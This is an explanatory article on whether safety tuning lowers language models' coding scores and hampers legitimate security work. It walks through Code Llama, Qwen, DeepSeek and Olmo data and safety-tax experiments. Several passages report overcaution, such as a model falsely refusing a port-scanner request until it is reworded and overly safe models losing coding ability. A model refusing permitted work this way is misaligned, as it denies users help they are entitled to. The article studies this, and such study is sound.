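# How Safety Tuning Affects Code Generation and Security Engineering in Language Models

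## What is safety tuning, and how could it change a model's coding and security work?

Safety tuning is training meant to make a language model behave safely. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text and code, then train it further to follow instructions. This later stage includes examples of harmful requests that the model should turn down. The part that teaches a model to decline or limit its help is called harmlessness training.

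Safety tuning is intended to reduce harmful answers, but it may have other effects. A model that has learned to refuse may not write code as well as it did before. It may also refuse legitimate security work, because defending a computer system involves a good deal of attacking it, and a request for help with that can look just like a request the model has learned to decline.

### How a base model becomes a chat variant

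A model gains a lot of its ability to program before anyone teaches it to refuse. Training starts with pretraining, which takes most of the time and computing and in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the whole sequence, because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and the intermediate and finished versions of its Olmo 3 models. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), pretraining took about 47 of some 56 days. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens and then on 100 billion more that the team had picked to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. Its combined score on coding tests rose from 19.8 to 31.9 during that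 second, much shorter stage.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, gives an example involving code. Asked what a list in a short Python function was for, the base model GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options. The version trained on instructions explained the list, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 answered the question in about half of repeated attempts, so it had some of the knowledge but often failed to use it.

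The word "base" is a little imprecise in practice. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included some instruction data in those extra 100 billion tokens. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) goes further by placing safety data in the final part of pretraining, which slightly reduces capability.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to a collection of requests. The harmlessness data pairs harmful requests with refusals, and often also includes innocent requests that only sound suspicious.

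Much of the change in refusing seems to happen during SFT. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set to successive versions of Olmo 3 7B and had another model judge the answers. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After SFT, the rate was 3.0% for the Instruct branch, which answers directly, and 8.9% for the Think branch, which reasons at length first. The rate rose in both branches during preference training and ended at 3.9% for Instruct and 7.6% for Think. SFT changes many things at once, so these results don't show how much of the drop came from the safety examples.

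The make-up of those examples could also affect ordinary tasks. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a recipe for adding safety data to existing models, which includes mixing in general instructions. It also comments on safety data in which nearly every short task request gets a refusal. A model trained on such data could plausibly learn to treat the short, blunt form of a request like "write a port scanner" as a warning sign.

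In preference training the model learns from comparisons between answers. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same request. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. For a request x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the training makes this quantity small:

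−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the expression shrinks as the preferred answer's score increases relative to the other answer's. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise those scores, with a penalty for moving far from the SFT version.

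InstructGPT's training prioritised helpfulness and did not teach refusal. In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) taught a model to refuse as well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful answers and, at each turn, to pick the more harmful of two responses. Training then favoured the less harmful response. The first batch held about 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 about helpfulness. The team acknowledges that this method taught the model what to avoid but gave it little idea of what a good reply to a dangerous request looks like. A flat "I can't answer that" was therefore probably enough to score well. Some early versions recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure.

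Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the SFT version as a fixed reference. Harmlessness data can be included as pairs in which the safer answer is preferred, but not every preference set is built that way. To improve reasoning in Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a much weaker one in the same family for all prompts, including safety prompts.

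In reinforcement learning on tests, each coding problem comes with test cases, and the trainer runs the model's code against them to compute a reward. Ettinger and colleagues tried two rewards: the share of tests passed, and a score of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Neither reward measures whether the code is safe to deploy unless someone writes a test for that. The team's data for this stage has no safety category, but the method doesn't rule one out. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on harmful prompts for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and tracks both its refusal rate and a coding score.

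Safety examples make up a small part of the data throughout. These are the counts for the Think branch of Olmo 3, with the 7-billion-parameter model's figures for SFT:

| Stage | All prompts | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,268,468 | 669,354 (30%) | 89,642 (4%) |
| DPO | 200,000 | 23,384 (12%) | 11,881 (6%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 | 23,110 (22%) | no such category |

A chat variant is a base model that has gone through some or all of these stages. If a chat variant and its base model differ in how well they write code, safety data is one of several possible causes.

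### Refusals from the weights and refusals from a filter

Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than from the model's training. A company that runs a model as an online service can add a classifier that inspects requests or answers and can block them, regardless of what the model itself would do. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes several filters that developers made by retraining ordinary language models. WildGuard, built on Mistral-7B, checks for malicious prompts, risky answers and refusals. ShieldGemma comes in three sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

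The user may see much the same message whether the model refuses a request or a filter blocks it. Harmlessness training changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open model gets its effects too. The filter stays on the company's servers, where the company can tighten it overnight or lift it for one customer without changing the model. A refusal count taken through a commercial service therefore combines model refusals with filter blocks, unless the service reports which of them occurred.

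Safety filters and safety-tuned models can share training data. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the WildGuard filter, is also one of the three sources of safety prompts for Olmo 3. If a dataset like that labels too much discussion of security as harmful, both the filter and the tuned model may make the same mistake.

Developers can also put a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before every conversation. This too can cause refusals without any training, but it can also be used during training. Latif and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with a safety instruction in place, then tested it without one, because users of an open model can't be relied on to add it.

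### Ability lost, ability withheld, output changed

A chat variant could do worse than its base model on a task for at least three reasons, and each would need a different fix.

A model may lose a coding ability during safety tuning. For example, suppose the base model usually writes a correct function for merging overlapping time slots in a calendar, but the chat variant's version always drops the last slot, even when the user rewords the request or asks for fifty more attempts.

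A model may also have the ability but withhold it. Suppose a network administrator asks for a script that lists the open ports on her own server (ports are the numbered channels through which programs accept connections). The model declines, but when she asks for a "connectivity checker" instead, it gives her working code. Her first request was legitimate, so the model's response to it was a false refusal. Later measurements use the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests in a test set that a model refuses. A model can also withhold only part of its help. It might explain port scanning but leave out the script, which would be a safe completion, an answer that helps as far as the developer's safety policy allows.

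In other cases the model answers in full, but tuning has changed the output. Asked for a function that looks up a customer by name in a database, the base model pastes the name into the database command, which lets an attacker enter a command in place of a name. The chat variant passes the name separately, as data. Both functions find the right customer. This change is an improvement, but training could also make the output worse, or change only its style and variety. Bai and colleagues note that models tuned by reinforcement learning typically produce a much narrower range of outputs.

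That narrowing makes test scores harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues point out that a test with a rigid format can be a poor fit for a tuned model, because every answer the format permits may be far from anything the model would normally write. The score then drops because the model's style has changed, but it looks as if the model has lost ability. To find out why a score dropped, a researcher has to reword the request, draw many samples, switch off the filter where possible, and read the code.

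### Scoring code by running it

Most measurements of coding ability come from functional tests, in which the evaluator runs the model's program and checks the results. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ pose short Python problems and use many more test cases than the original HumanEval and MBPP, which let some wrong programs pass. LiveCodeBench is much harder. It takes problems from programming contests and keeps adding new ones, so evaluators can pick problems too recent to have been in a model's training data. The final Olmo 3 7B Instruct model scores 77.2 on HumanEval+, 60.2 on MBPP+ and 29.5 on LiveCodeBench.

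Those scores are pass@1, the expected share of problems that a single sampled answer solves. Because models answer with some randomness, evaluators usually draw several answers per problem and average the results. Ettinger and colleagues draw ten. If a model gets all ten right on one problem, five on a second and none on a third, its pass@1 over the three is (1.0 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 50%. A related measure, pass@k, is the expected share of problems for which at least one of k answers works. Across 14 models, the standard deviation between repeated runs averaged 0.46 points on HumanEval+ and under 0.3 on the other two, so a half-point gap between two models is very weak evidence that one is better.

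Pass@1 doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong programs, because both fail the tests. A model that refuses half the time and is otherwise perfect gets the same score as one that always answers and is wrong half the time. Pass@1 also doesn't distinguish between the two database functions above, which would both pass because neither test suite includes an attack.

People commonly call a loss of capability from this sort of training an alignment tax. The InstructGPT paper did much to popularize the phrase. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse than GPT-3 at some public language tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and they reversed most of the losses by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use unaligned models. Their tests for the tax did not measure programming,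 and the training that caused it did not teach refusal, so the finding does not show how harmlessness training affects code.

### Why security work is the hard case

Most harmful requests are recognizable from their wording. Bai and colleagues mention planning a bank robbery as the kind of request their crowdworkers tried, and a model needs little context to recognize that as harmful. Security requests are harder to judge from their wording because attackers and defenders use the same terms and methods.

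Security analysts reverse-engineer malware, which means taking it apart to learn things like which files it encrypts and which server it contacts, so that they can write a rule to detect it. A criminal who wants to improve the malware would ask many of the same questions. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. An administrator who has just installed a fix may run a published exploit against her own server to check that the fix holds, and an intruder can use the same file to break into somebody else's. Companies hire penetration testers to get into their networks by whatever means an intruder would use and to report how they did it. Penetration testers differ from intruders in having a signed contract, but the contract isn't in the prompt, and any user can claim to have permission.

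These are dual-use requests, whose answers serve both defenders and attackers. Bai and colleagues observe that a model can do well on harmlessness just by learning to classify requests as harmful. But whether a dual-use request is harmful depends on who is asking and whose machine it is, and the text often doesn't include those facts. A more capable model may interpret the available clues better, but it can't supply the missing facts. Developers therefore have to choose between a strict model that turns away defenders and a looser one that helps some attackers.

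In 2022, before refusal training was part of the method, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI at first asked contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would end up using the text. They noted that even toxic writing might be useful to someone training a program to detect it.

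## Do chat versions of code models score lower than their base models?

Chat versions usually score higher than their base models. Across 13 pairs of base and chat models from three families of open code models from 2023 and 2024, the chat model did better on HumanEval in 12 pairs and on MBPP in 10. The one clear loss was the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama's on HumanEval, which its developers partly attribute to safety.

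*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models that Meta made by training its general-purpose model Llama 2 on much more code. Each of the four sizes has a base model, a chat version called Instruct and a version specialised in Python. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) and *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) cover the code models of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The table gives the pass@1 scores, in per cent, that each developer reported for its own models.

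| Model | HumanEval, base → chat | Change | MBPP, base → chat | Change | Python version (HumanEval, MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 33.5 → 34.8 | +1.3 | 41.4 → 44.4 | +3.0 | 38.4, 47.6 |
| Code Llama 13B | 36.0 → 42.7 | +6.7 | 47.0 → 49.4 | +2.4 | 43.3, 49.0 |
| Code Llama 34B | 48.8 → 41.5 | −7.3 | 55.0 → 57.0 | +2.0 | 53.7, 56.2 |
| Code Llama 70B | 53.0 → 67.8 | +14.8 | 62.4 → 62.2 | −0.2 | 57.3, 65.6 |
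| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 34.8 → 65.2 | +30.4 | 46.2 → 49.4 | +3.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 49.4 → 78.6 | +29.2 | 60.6 → 65.4 | +4.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 56.1 → 79.3 | +23.2 | 66.0 → 70.0 | +4.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 28.0 → 61.6 | +33.6 | 52.9 → 52.4 | −0.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 43.9 → 70.7 | +26.8 | 69.2 → 69.2 | 0.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 52.4 → 84.1 | +31.7 | 72.2 → 73.6 | +1.4 | – |
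| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.6 → 88.4 | +26.8 | 76.9 → 83.5 | +6.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 64.0 → 89.6 | +25.6 | 81.0 → 86.2 | +5.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 65.9 → 92.7 | +26.8 | 83.0 → 90.2 | +7.2 | – |

The MBPP scores can only be compared within a model family, because the developers ran the test differently. For example, DeepSeek's 33B base model scores 66.0 in DeepSeek's own report and 74.2 in the main MBPP column of the Qwen report.

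The chat variants of the DeepSeek and Qwen models score 23 to 34 points higher than their base models on HumanEval, but at most about 7 points higher on MBPP. Both tests ask for short Python functions, so if the extra training had simply made the models better at programming, the two scores should have risen more evenly. The smallest Qwen chat model scores more than twice as high as its base model on HumanEval but half a point lower on MBPP, and on the stricter MBPP+ the score drops from 47.1 to 43.7.

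Chat variants may score higher on HumanEval because they cope better with the way it presents problems, or because developers' instruction data closely resembles it. The Qwen team removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words with the tests, but that wouldn't catch a reworded problem. Rozière and colleagues kept synthetic exercises out of their base models' training because they feared narrowing the models to simple tasks like those in HumanEval and MBPP. Still, some of the improvement is probably real. On CRUXEval, which asks a model to work out a function's input or output instead of writing code, the 7B Qwen chat model scored about 66 on both halves of the test, up from about 56 for its base model.

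### The loss in Code Llama 34B

Meta trained the three smaller Instruct models on about 5 billion further tokens. Much of the data came from the private dataset behind Llama 2's chat models, which covers both helpfulness and safety. It has thousands of supervised examples and millions more that Meta made by generating several answers and selecting one with a reward model. Few of these examples involve code, so Meta built a second dataset. It used Llama 2 70B to generate 62,000 interview-style programming questions, then removed duplicates, leaving about 52,000. For each question, it used Code Llama 7B to generate unit tests and ten solutions, and kept the first solution that passed. This gave about 14,000 examples. Meta also mixed in a little of the original training data (6% code and 2% ordinary text) to preserve the models' existing abilities.

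The safety part of this training clearly reduced toxic output. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful language, the share of toxic outputs from the 34B model fell from 17.62% to zero. Rozière and colleagues say the gain in safety came with a moderate drop in code generation performance. They suggest that following instructions and "being overly safe" can lower scores, citing the 34B model's HumanEval score as an example. They also report that longer fine-tuning tends to lower coding performance, because the instruction data prioritises safety.

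That may be right, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it. A code model trained on 5 billion tokens of mostly ordinary conversation could get worse at coding because so little of that training is code, even if none of the conversations concerned safety. The developers themselves give two causes, only one of which is caution.

The drop is also less certain than it looks. The team computed pass@1 on HumanEval's 164 problems by greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per problem. The fall from 48.8% to 41.5% therefore means the base model solved 80 problems and the chat variant solved 68. If we treat the 164 problems as a sample of all the problems one might have asked, each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing the two models problem by problem would estimate the difference more precisely, but that requires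 the individual results.

Other tests of the same pair show little or no loss. The Instruct model gained 2 points on MBPP. On versions of HumanEval in six other programming languages its average went from 36.4 to 36.1, with PHP down 7.5 points and TypeScript up 7.0. Most tellingly, when the team sampled several answers per problem, pass@10 on HumanEval was 77.2% for the Instruct model and 76.8% for the base. The chat variant could evidently still write the solutions, although its single most probable answer was wrong more often. This looks more like changed output than lost ability. (MBPP gives a different picture: at pass@100, all four Instruct models score lower than their base models, by 1.2 to 5.7 points, so the tuning may have cost them some variety.)

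The scores also depend on who ran the test. When the Qwen team tested Code Llama 34B Instruct, it scored 48.2 on HumanEval, nearly 7 points above Meta's figure. DeepSeek's team had earlier re-run the 34B base model and also got 48.2. The gap disappears in these outside measurements, but the comparison is rough because the two laboratories used different set-ups.

The same two re-tests cover the other sizes:

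| Code Llama on HumanEval | Base, Meta | Base, DeepSeek's re-run | Instruct, Meta | Instruct, Qwen team's re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.5 | 31.7 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| 13B | 36.0 | 36.0 | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| 34B | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.5 | 48.2 |
| 70B | 53.0 | – | 67.8 | 72.0 |

The base models' scores differed by less than 2 points between laboratories, while the Instruct models' scores differed by 2.5 to 6.7 points. Seven models are too few to prove much, but chat variants seem more sensitive to how a laboratory runs the test, and there is a good mechanical reason to expect this.

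### How the format of an answer changes the score

A HumanEval problem consists of the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. A base model continues the text, so it naturally writes the body of the function. The simplest test harness (the program that runs the model's code against the tests) joins the problem and the continuation into one file and executes it. A chat variant has learned to reply to people, and it may well begin with a friendly sentence. The harness then tries to run something like this:

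```
def add_tax(price):
    """Return the price with 20% tax added."""
Sure! Here is the completed function:
    return price * 1.2
```

The calculation is correct, but Python stops with a syntax error at "Sure!" and the model gets no credit. A more careful harness extracts the code from the reply and discards the rest. Base models can cause a similar problem by finishing the function and then writing unrelated code until something cuts them off. A harness designed to handle one kind of model's output can penalise the other kind.

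*Code Llama* gives an idea of how large the effect can be. It compares Instruct models trained with and without the 14,000 coding examples, using two kinds of prompt on MBPP. One included three worked examples. The other had none and told the model to put its code between a pair of tags. The 13B model trained without the coding examples scored 46.2% with the first prompt and 20.4% with the second. Training on the coding examples raised those scores to 49.4% and 40.2%, a gain of about 3 points where the prompt showed the model what an answer should look like and about 20 points where it didn't. According to the paper, models trained without this data sometimes failed to follow the requested format. The 7B model had no such trouble and scored about 37% with the second prompt whether or not it was trained on the coding examples, so the effect is hard to predict.

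This could also help explain the 34B model's mixed results. Meta's main tests included no worked examples for HumanEval and three for MBPP. The Instruct model scored lower than its base model on HumanEval and higher on MBPP, as one would expect if part of its trouble was with format.

Prompts that ask for reasoning can also shift scores. The DeepSeek team told its chat variants to write a step-by-step outline before the code. On 180 recent problems from LeetCode programming contests, this raised the 6.7B model's score from 19.4% to 21.1% and the 33B model's from 27.8% to 28.9%, but did not change the 1.3B model's. The 6.7B model's score rose from 12.1% to 17.6% on medium problems and fell from 9.1% to 4.5% on hard ones, though that drop represents only two of the 44 hard problems.

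Base models and their chat variants are sometimes tested on different versions of the same benchmark. BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark that involves using software libraries, has a "complete" version, which supplies the start of a function, and an "instruct" version, which states the task as a request. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* gives base models' scores on the first and chat variants' scores on the second. The 7B base model scores 45.8 and its chat variant 41.0, while the 32B base model scores 53.6 and its chat variant 49.6. These differences of 4 to 5 points can't be used to measure an alignment tax, because the models were given different versions of the test.

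A very low score can reflect something other than ability. In the Qwen team's tests, Code Llama 70B Instruct solved 72.0% of HumanEval but only 3.3% of a set of recent LiveCodeBench problems, while the 7B Instruct model solved 7.1% of the same set. The largest model in the family is unlikely to be the worst at programming contests. It may have refused some of the problems, since it has a history of false refusals, or the prompt may have suited it badly.

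### Anthropic's result from 2022

An earlier Anthropic experiment avoids one of these difficulties because its alignment training involved hardly any code. Bai and colleagues started from models of up to 52 billion parameters that the company had already fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub, then applied their usual helpful-and-harmless RLHF. The crowdworkers who compared responses were not asked to test programming and probably knew little about it, so any change in coding scores had to come indirectly from training on ordinary conversation.

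The larger models improved on HumanEval and the smaller ones got worse. The team left out its 3-billion-parameter code model because the reinforcement learning was unstable. Results on general language tests were much the same. Small models scored much lower than before, which the team called severe alignment taxes, while the 13B and 52B models improved when the prompt had no worked examples and scored about the same when it had some. One possible reason the team mentions is that the human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, so it may have suited large models better.

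RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, so Bai and colleagues worried that the result might depend on how they sampled those answers. They tried ten combinations of sampling settings on the 52B models, before and after RLHF, and compared each model's best result at every value of k from 1 to 100. The RLHF version scored higher at every k, though they describe the improvement as modest. A simpler method, adding a prompt to the original code model, raised HumanEval scores slightly more than RLHF did. The prompt described a helpful assistant, included a couple of coding examples, and had the assistant claim to have already tested the function.

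If a prompt can do that, then RLHF may have improved the scores mainly by getting the model to use skills it already had. Another of the team's tests also suggests this. When the prompt contained buggy code, which usually makes a model write worse code, the RLHF models did no better than the originals.

In 2022 this was useful evidence against the fear that alignment training must damage a large model's other skills. The team's answer to whether it compromises large models' capabilities was an "almost-categorical no". But the training mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so gains from helpfulness training may have hidden smaller losses from harmlessness training. The programming evidence also came from a single test, on which models have since come close to the maximum score. By 2024 the 32B Qwen chat variant was scoring 92.7 on it. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) introduces a family of code models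 that generate text by diffusion, and still tests base and instruction models on HumanEval and MBPP. However, it treats both benchmarks as saturated and adds a harder set of Python problems to tell strong models apart.

### What else changes between the two models

A chat variant differs from its base model in instruction data, extra code, preference or reinforcement training, expected prompt format and safety data, and its score reflects their combined effect. If new coding examples add 12 points and safety examples subtract 3, the developer reports a gain of 9, which hides the loss from the safety examples. A model could also lose 5 points because its instruction data contained too little code, and people would wrongly attribute the loss to the safety examples.

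The three families were tuned very differently. DeepSeek used about 2 billion tokens of data, which *DeepSeek-Coder* describes only as "helpful and impartial human instructions". The Qwen team started with tens of millions of synthetic examples of mixed quality, then used millions of better ones. It discarded most examples that contained no code after finding that too many of them hurt code generation. It then used DPO for preference training, choosing the better of two programs by test results where the code could run on its own and by a language model's judgment otherwise. Neither report mentions safety examples in its account of this training.

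The two families with no reported safety data made the big gains on HumanEval, and Meta's family, which emphasised safety in training, made mostly small ones. But Meta also had only 14,000 new coding examples, so the amount of coding training could account for the whole difference.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of coding data can raise a model's scores. Rozière and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned the 34B Python version of Code Llama on 15,000 machine-written instructions. The resulting model, Unnatural Code Llama, scored 62.2 on HumanEval, up from 53.7, and 61.2 on MBPP, up from 56.2. It scored more than 20 points above the 34B Instruct model on HumanEval, but the two were fine-tuned from different models on different data.

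Comparing a chat model with the wrong base model can also be misleading. Meta trained Code Llama 70B Instruct from the 70B Python version, not from the general base model in the table. Compared with the Python version, Instruct gained 10.5 points on HumanEval instead of 14.8, and it lost 3.4 points on MBPP, where the table shows almost no change.

Developers also choose which version to release. Rozière and colleagues knew that longer tuning lowered coding scores, and say they aimed for high coding performance without compromising safety. The published Instruct models therefore reflect a balance the team found acceptable. A team that cared less about code might have used the same data and released a model with a much larger drop in coding scores.

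The same problem is larger in more recent models. The Olmo 3 base and chat scores given earlier can't be compared directly because they come from different sets of tests. Even if the tests matched, the difference could mostly reflect training on code, because coding prompts far outnumber safety prompts in the Think branch's supervised data. Measuring the effect of safety data on coding scores requires an experiment that varies only the safety examples.

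## Does harmlessness training by itself lower coding scores?

Harmlessness training can lower coding scores, but it doesn't have to. When researchers trained finished models further on safety data, coding scores fell by about 25 percentage points in the worst case and hardly changed in the best. The evidence about code is thin and comes mainly from two papers on fairly small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Several other experiments measure mathematics and science instead.

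Each of these experiments runs the same tests on a model before and after safety training. The model is not trained on new coding data in between, so the experiments avoid most of the problems with comparing base models and chat variants.

### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning training followed by safety training. For the first stage, they used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another team had made from an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. For the second, they fine-tuned all of its weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safer answers, in five passes through the data.

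They did this with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, the reasoning in every example is only "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other 1,000 examples came from a dataset that Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SafeChain*, in which the model reasons at length about each request before answering. The table's last column gives the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

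| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Qwen | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain examples | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

AIME and MATH-500 test mathematics, and GPQA asks graduate-level science questions. None of them tests code.

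DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. The SafeChain examples lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. Nearly half of that 7-point loss comes from AIME, where the model's correct answers fell from 12 to 9 out of 30.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. Training on DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of one model, LIMO, by 8 points without making it safer. The other model, from DeepSeek, dropped only 1 point. The team suspects this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's answers, so they were already close to what this model would write.

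This was an extreme form of safety training because the model saw only harmful requests. Safety prompts made up only 4% of the supervised data for Olmo 3 Think. The experiment shows that refusal examples can do serious damage on their own, but they may do much less when mixed with ordinary tasks. The experiment also used only supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

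### Coding scores before and after

Jiang and colleagues did test coding ability. They fine-tuned R1-7B and R1-8B, two small models that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its much larger R1, on two datasets made from the same 40,000 prompts. In one dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, without long reasoning. The other dataset, called SafeChain, has answers with reasoning written by a 70-billion-parameter R1 model, and the team kept a prompt only if a filter judged all five of the model's answers safe. StrongReject, in the last column, is a set of harmful requests.

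| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Safe answers on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 39.0 | 38.9 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| + GPT-3.5 answers | 62.2 | 48.9 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| + SafeChain | 63.4 | 49.7 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| R1-8B | 45.1 | 28.3 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| + GPT-3.5 answers | 51.2 | 28.6 | 17.4 | 98.1 |
| + SafeChain | 54.9 | 29.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 |

The GPT-3.5 answers made both models much safer but cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. SafeChain left those scores unchanged but improved safety much less.

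The gains on HumanEval are probably not real. A later paper reports a score of 89.6 for the untrained R1-7B on the same test, so something in Jiang and colleagues' set-up must have lowered their score, which was 39.0. They penalised repeated tokens on the coding tests, which may have damaged some programs, or their harness may have failed to extract the code. The two papers' LiveCodeBench scores are close, at 39.3 and 39.8, so that result looks more trustworthy.

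In the later paper, *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of safety training. One was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The other was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt (four in this case), a judge scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The researchers measured coding ability on HumanEval and 166 recent LiveCodeBench problems. Each table cell gives the result before safety training, after SFT and after GRPO.

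| Model | HumanEval (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Solved on both tests, out of 330 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 89.6 / 80.5 / 84.8 | 39.8 / 31.3 / 34.9 | 213 / 184 / 197 |
| R1-14B | 88.4 / 76.2 / 89.0 | 50.0 / 40.4 / 49.4 | 228 / 192 / 228 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.7 / 89.6 / 93.3 | 53.0 / 44.6 / 48.1 | 245 / 221 / 233 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.6 / 81.1 / – | 30.7 / 26.7 / – | 193 / 177 / – |

SFT lowered every score. GRPO lowered the scores of two models by less and made no overall difference to R1-14B.

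### Which losses are larger than the noise?

The standard error given earlier for Code Llama 34B comes from a simple formula. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for a score of 80% on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 164), or about 3.1 points. It is about 2.4 points for a score of 68% on MBPP+, which has 378 problems, and about 3.8 points for a score of 40% on 166 LiveCodeBench problems.

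The difference between two scores is noisier than either score. If we treat two HumanEval results near 80% as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so a drop smaller than around 9 points could plausibly be chance. Many reported drops are smaller than that.

But the two results aren't independent, because both models answered the same problems. Problems that both solve, or both fail, reveal nothing about the change. Let b be the number that only the earlier model solved and c the number that only the later one solved. The drop is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is about

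√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

R1-7B's correct HumanEval answers fell from 147 to 132 after SFT, a drop of 9.1 percentage points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.9 points. The paper gives only the totals, but if we could compare the models problem by problem, the standard error would be 3.0 points if the safety-trained model had lost 20 problems and gained 5, or 2.3 points if it had lost 15 and gained none.

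When we combine the two tests without pairing, SFT lowered scores across all 330 problems by 8.8 points for R1-7B, 10.9 for R1-14B and 7.3 for Qwen3-4B, with standard errors of 3.1 to 3.4. All three drops are more than twice their standard error, so they are probably real. The 4.7-point drop for Qwen3-1.7B is only about one and a half times its standard error, as is the largest of the GRPO drops.

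The LiveCodeBench losses from the GPT-3.5 answers are far too large to be noise. Jiang and colleagues used version 5 of the test, which has 880 problems according to *RESCUE* (2025), a paper on secure code generation. With that many problems, the standard error of R1-7B's 25-point drop would be about 2 points. Even with only 166 problems, it would be under 5 points.

Training adds randomness too. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B three times from different random seeds, and the models solved 42, 44 and 47 of the LiveCodeBench problems. Averaging over many answers per problem, as RESCUE does with 100 on HumanEval+, doesn't reduce this randomness or make up for having too few problems.

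The well-supported losses in coding scores come from supervised training on refusals or on answers without long reasoning, in models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Neither paper uses HumanEval+ or MBPP+, and neither tests a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

### Why scores fall

One proposed explanation is forgetting. A model uses the same weights for coding and for refusing, so training on one can disturb the other. Suppose g_s is the gradient of the model's error on safety examples (the direction in which a change to the weights would increase that error fastest), and g_c is the gradient for coding. A small training step of size η on the safety examples changes the coding error by about

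−η (g_s · g_c)

When the two gradients conflict, the product in brackets is negative and the coding error goes up. The math is sound, but these papers report only scores, so we can't tell how often the gradients conflicted.

Shortened reasoning is a better-supported explanation. Jiang and colleagues used the same prompts in both datasets, and LiveCodeBench scores collapsed only when the answers lacked long reasoning. Contest problems require long reasoning, so a model that has learned to answer at once would do badly on them. But this can't fully explain the DirectRefusal result. If the model had merely stopped reasoning, it should have scored about as well as the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but it scored 8 points lower. It may have forgotten some mathematics or refused some of the questions.

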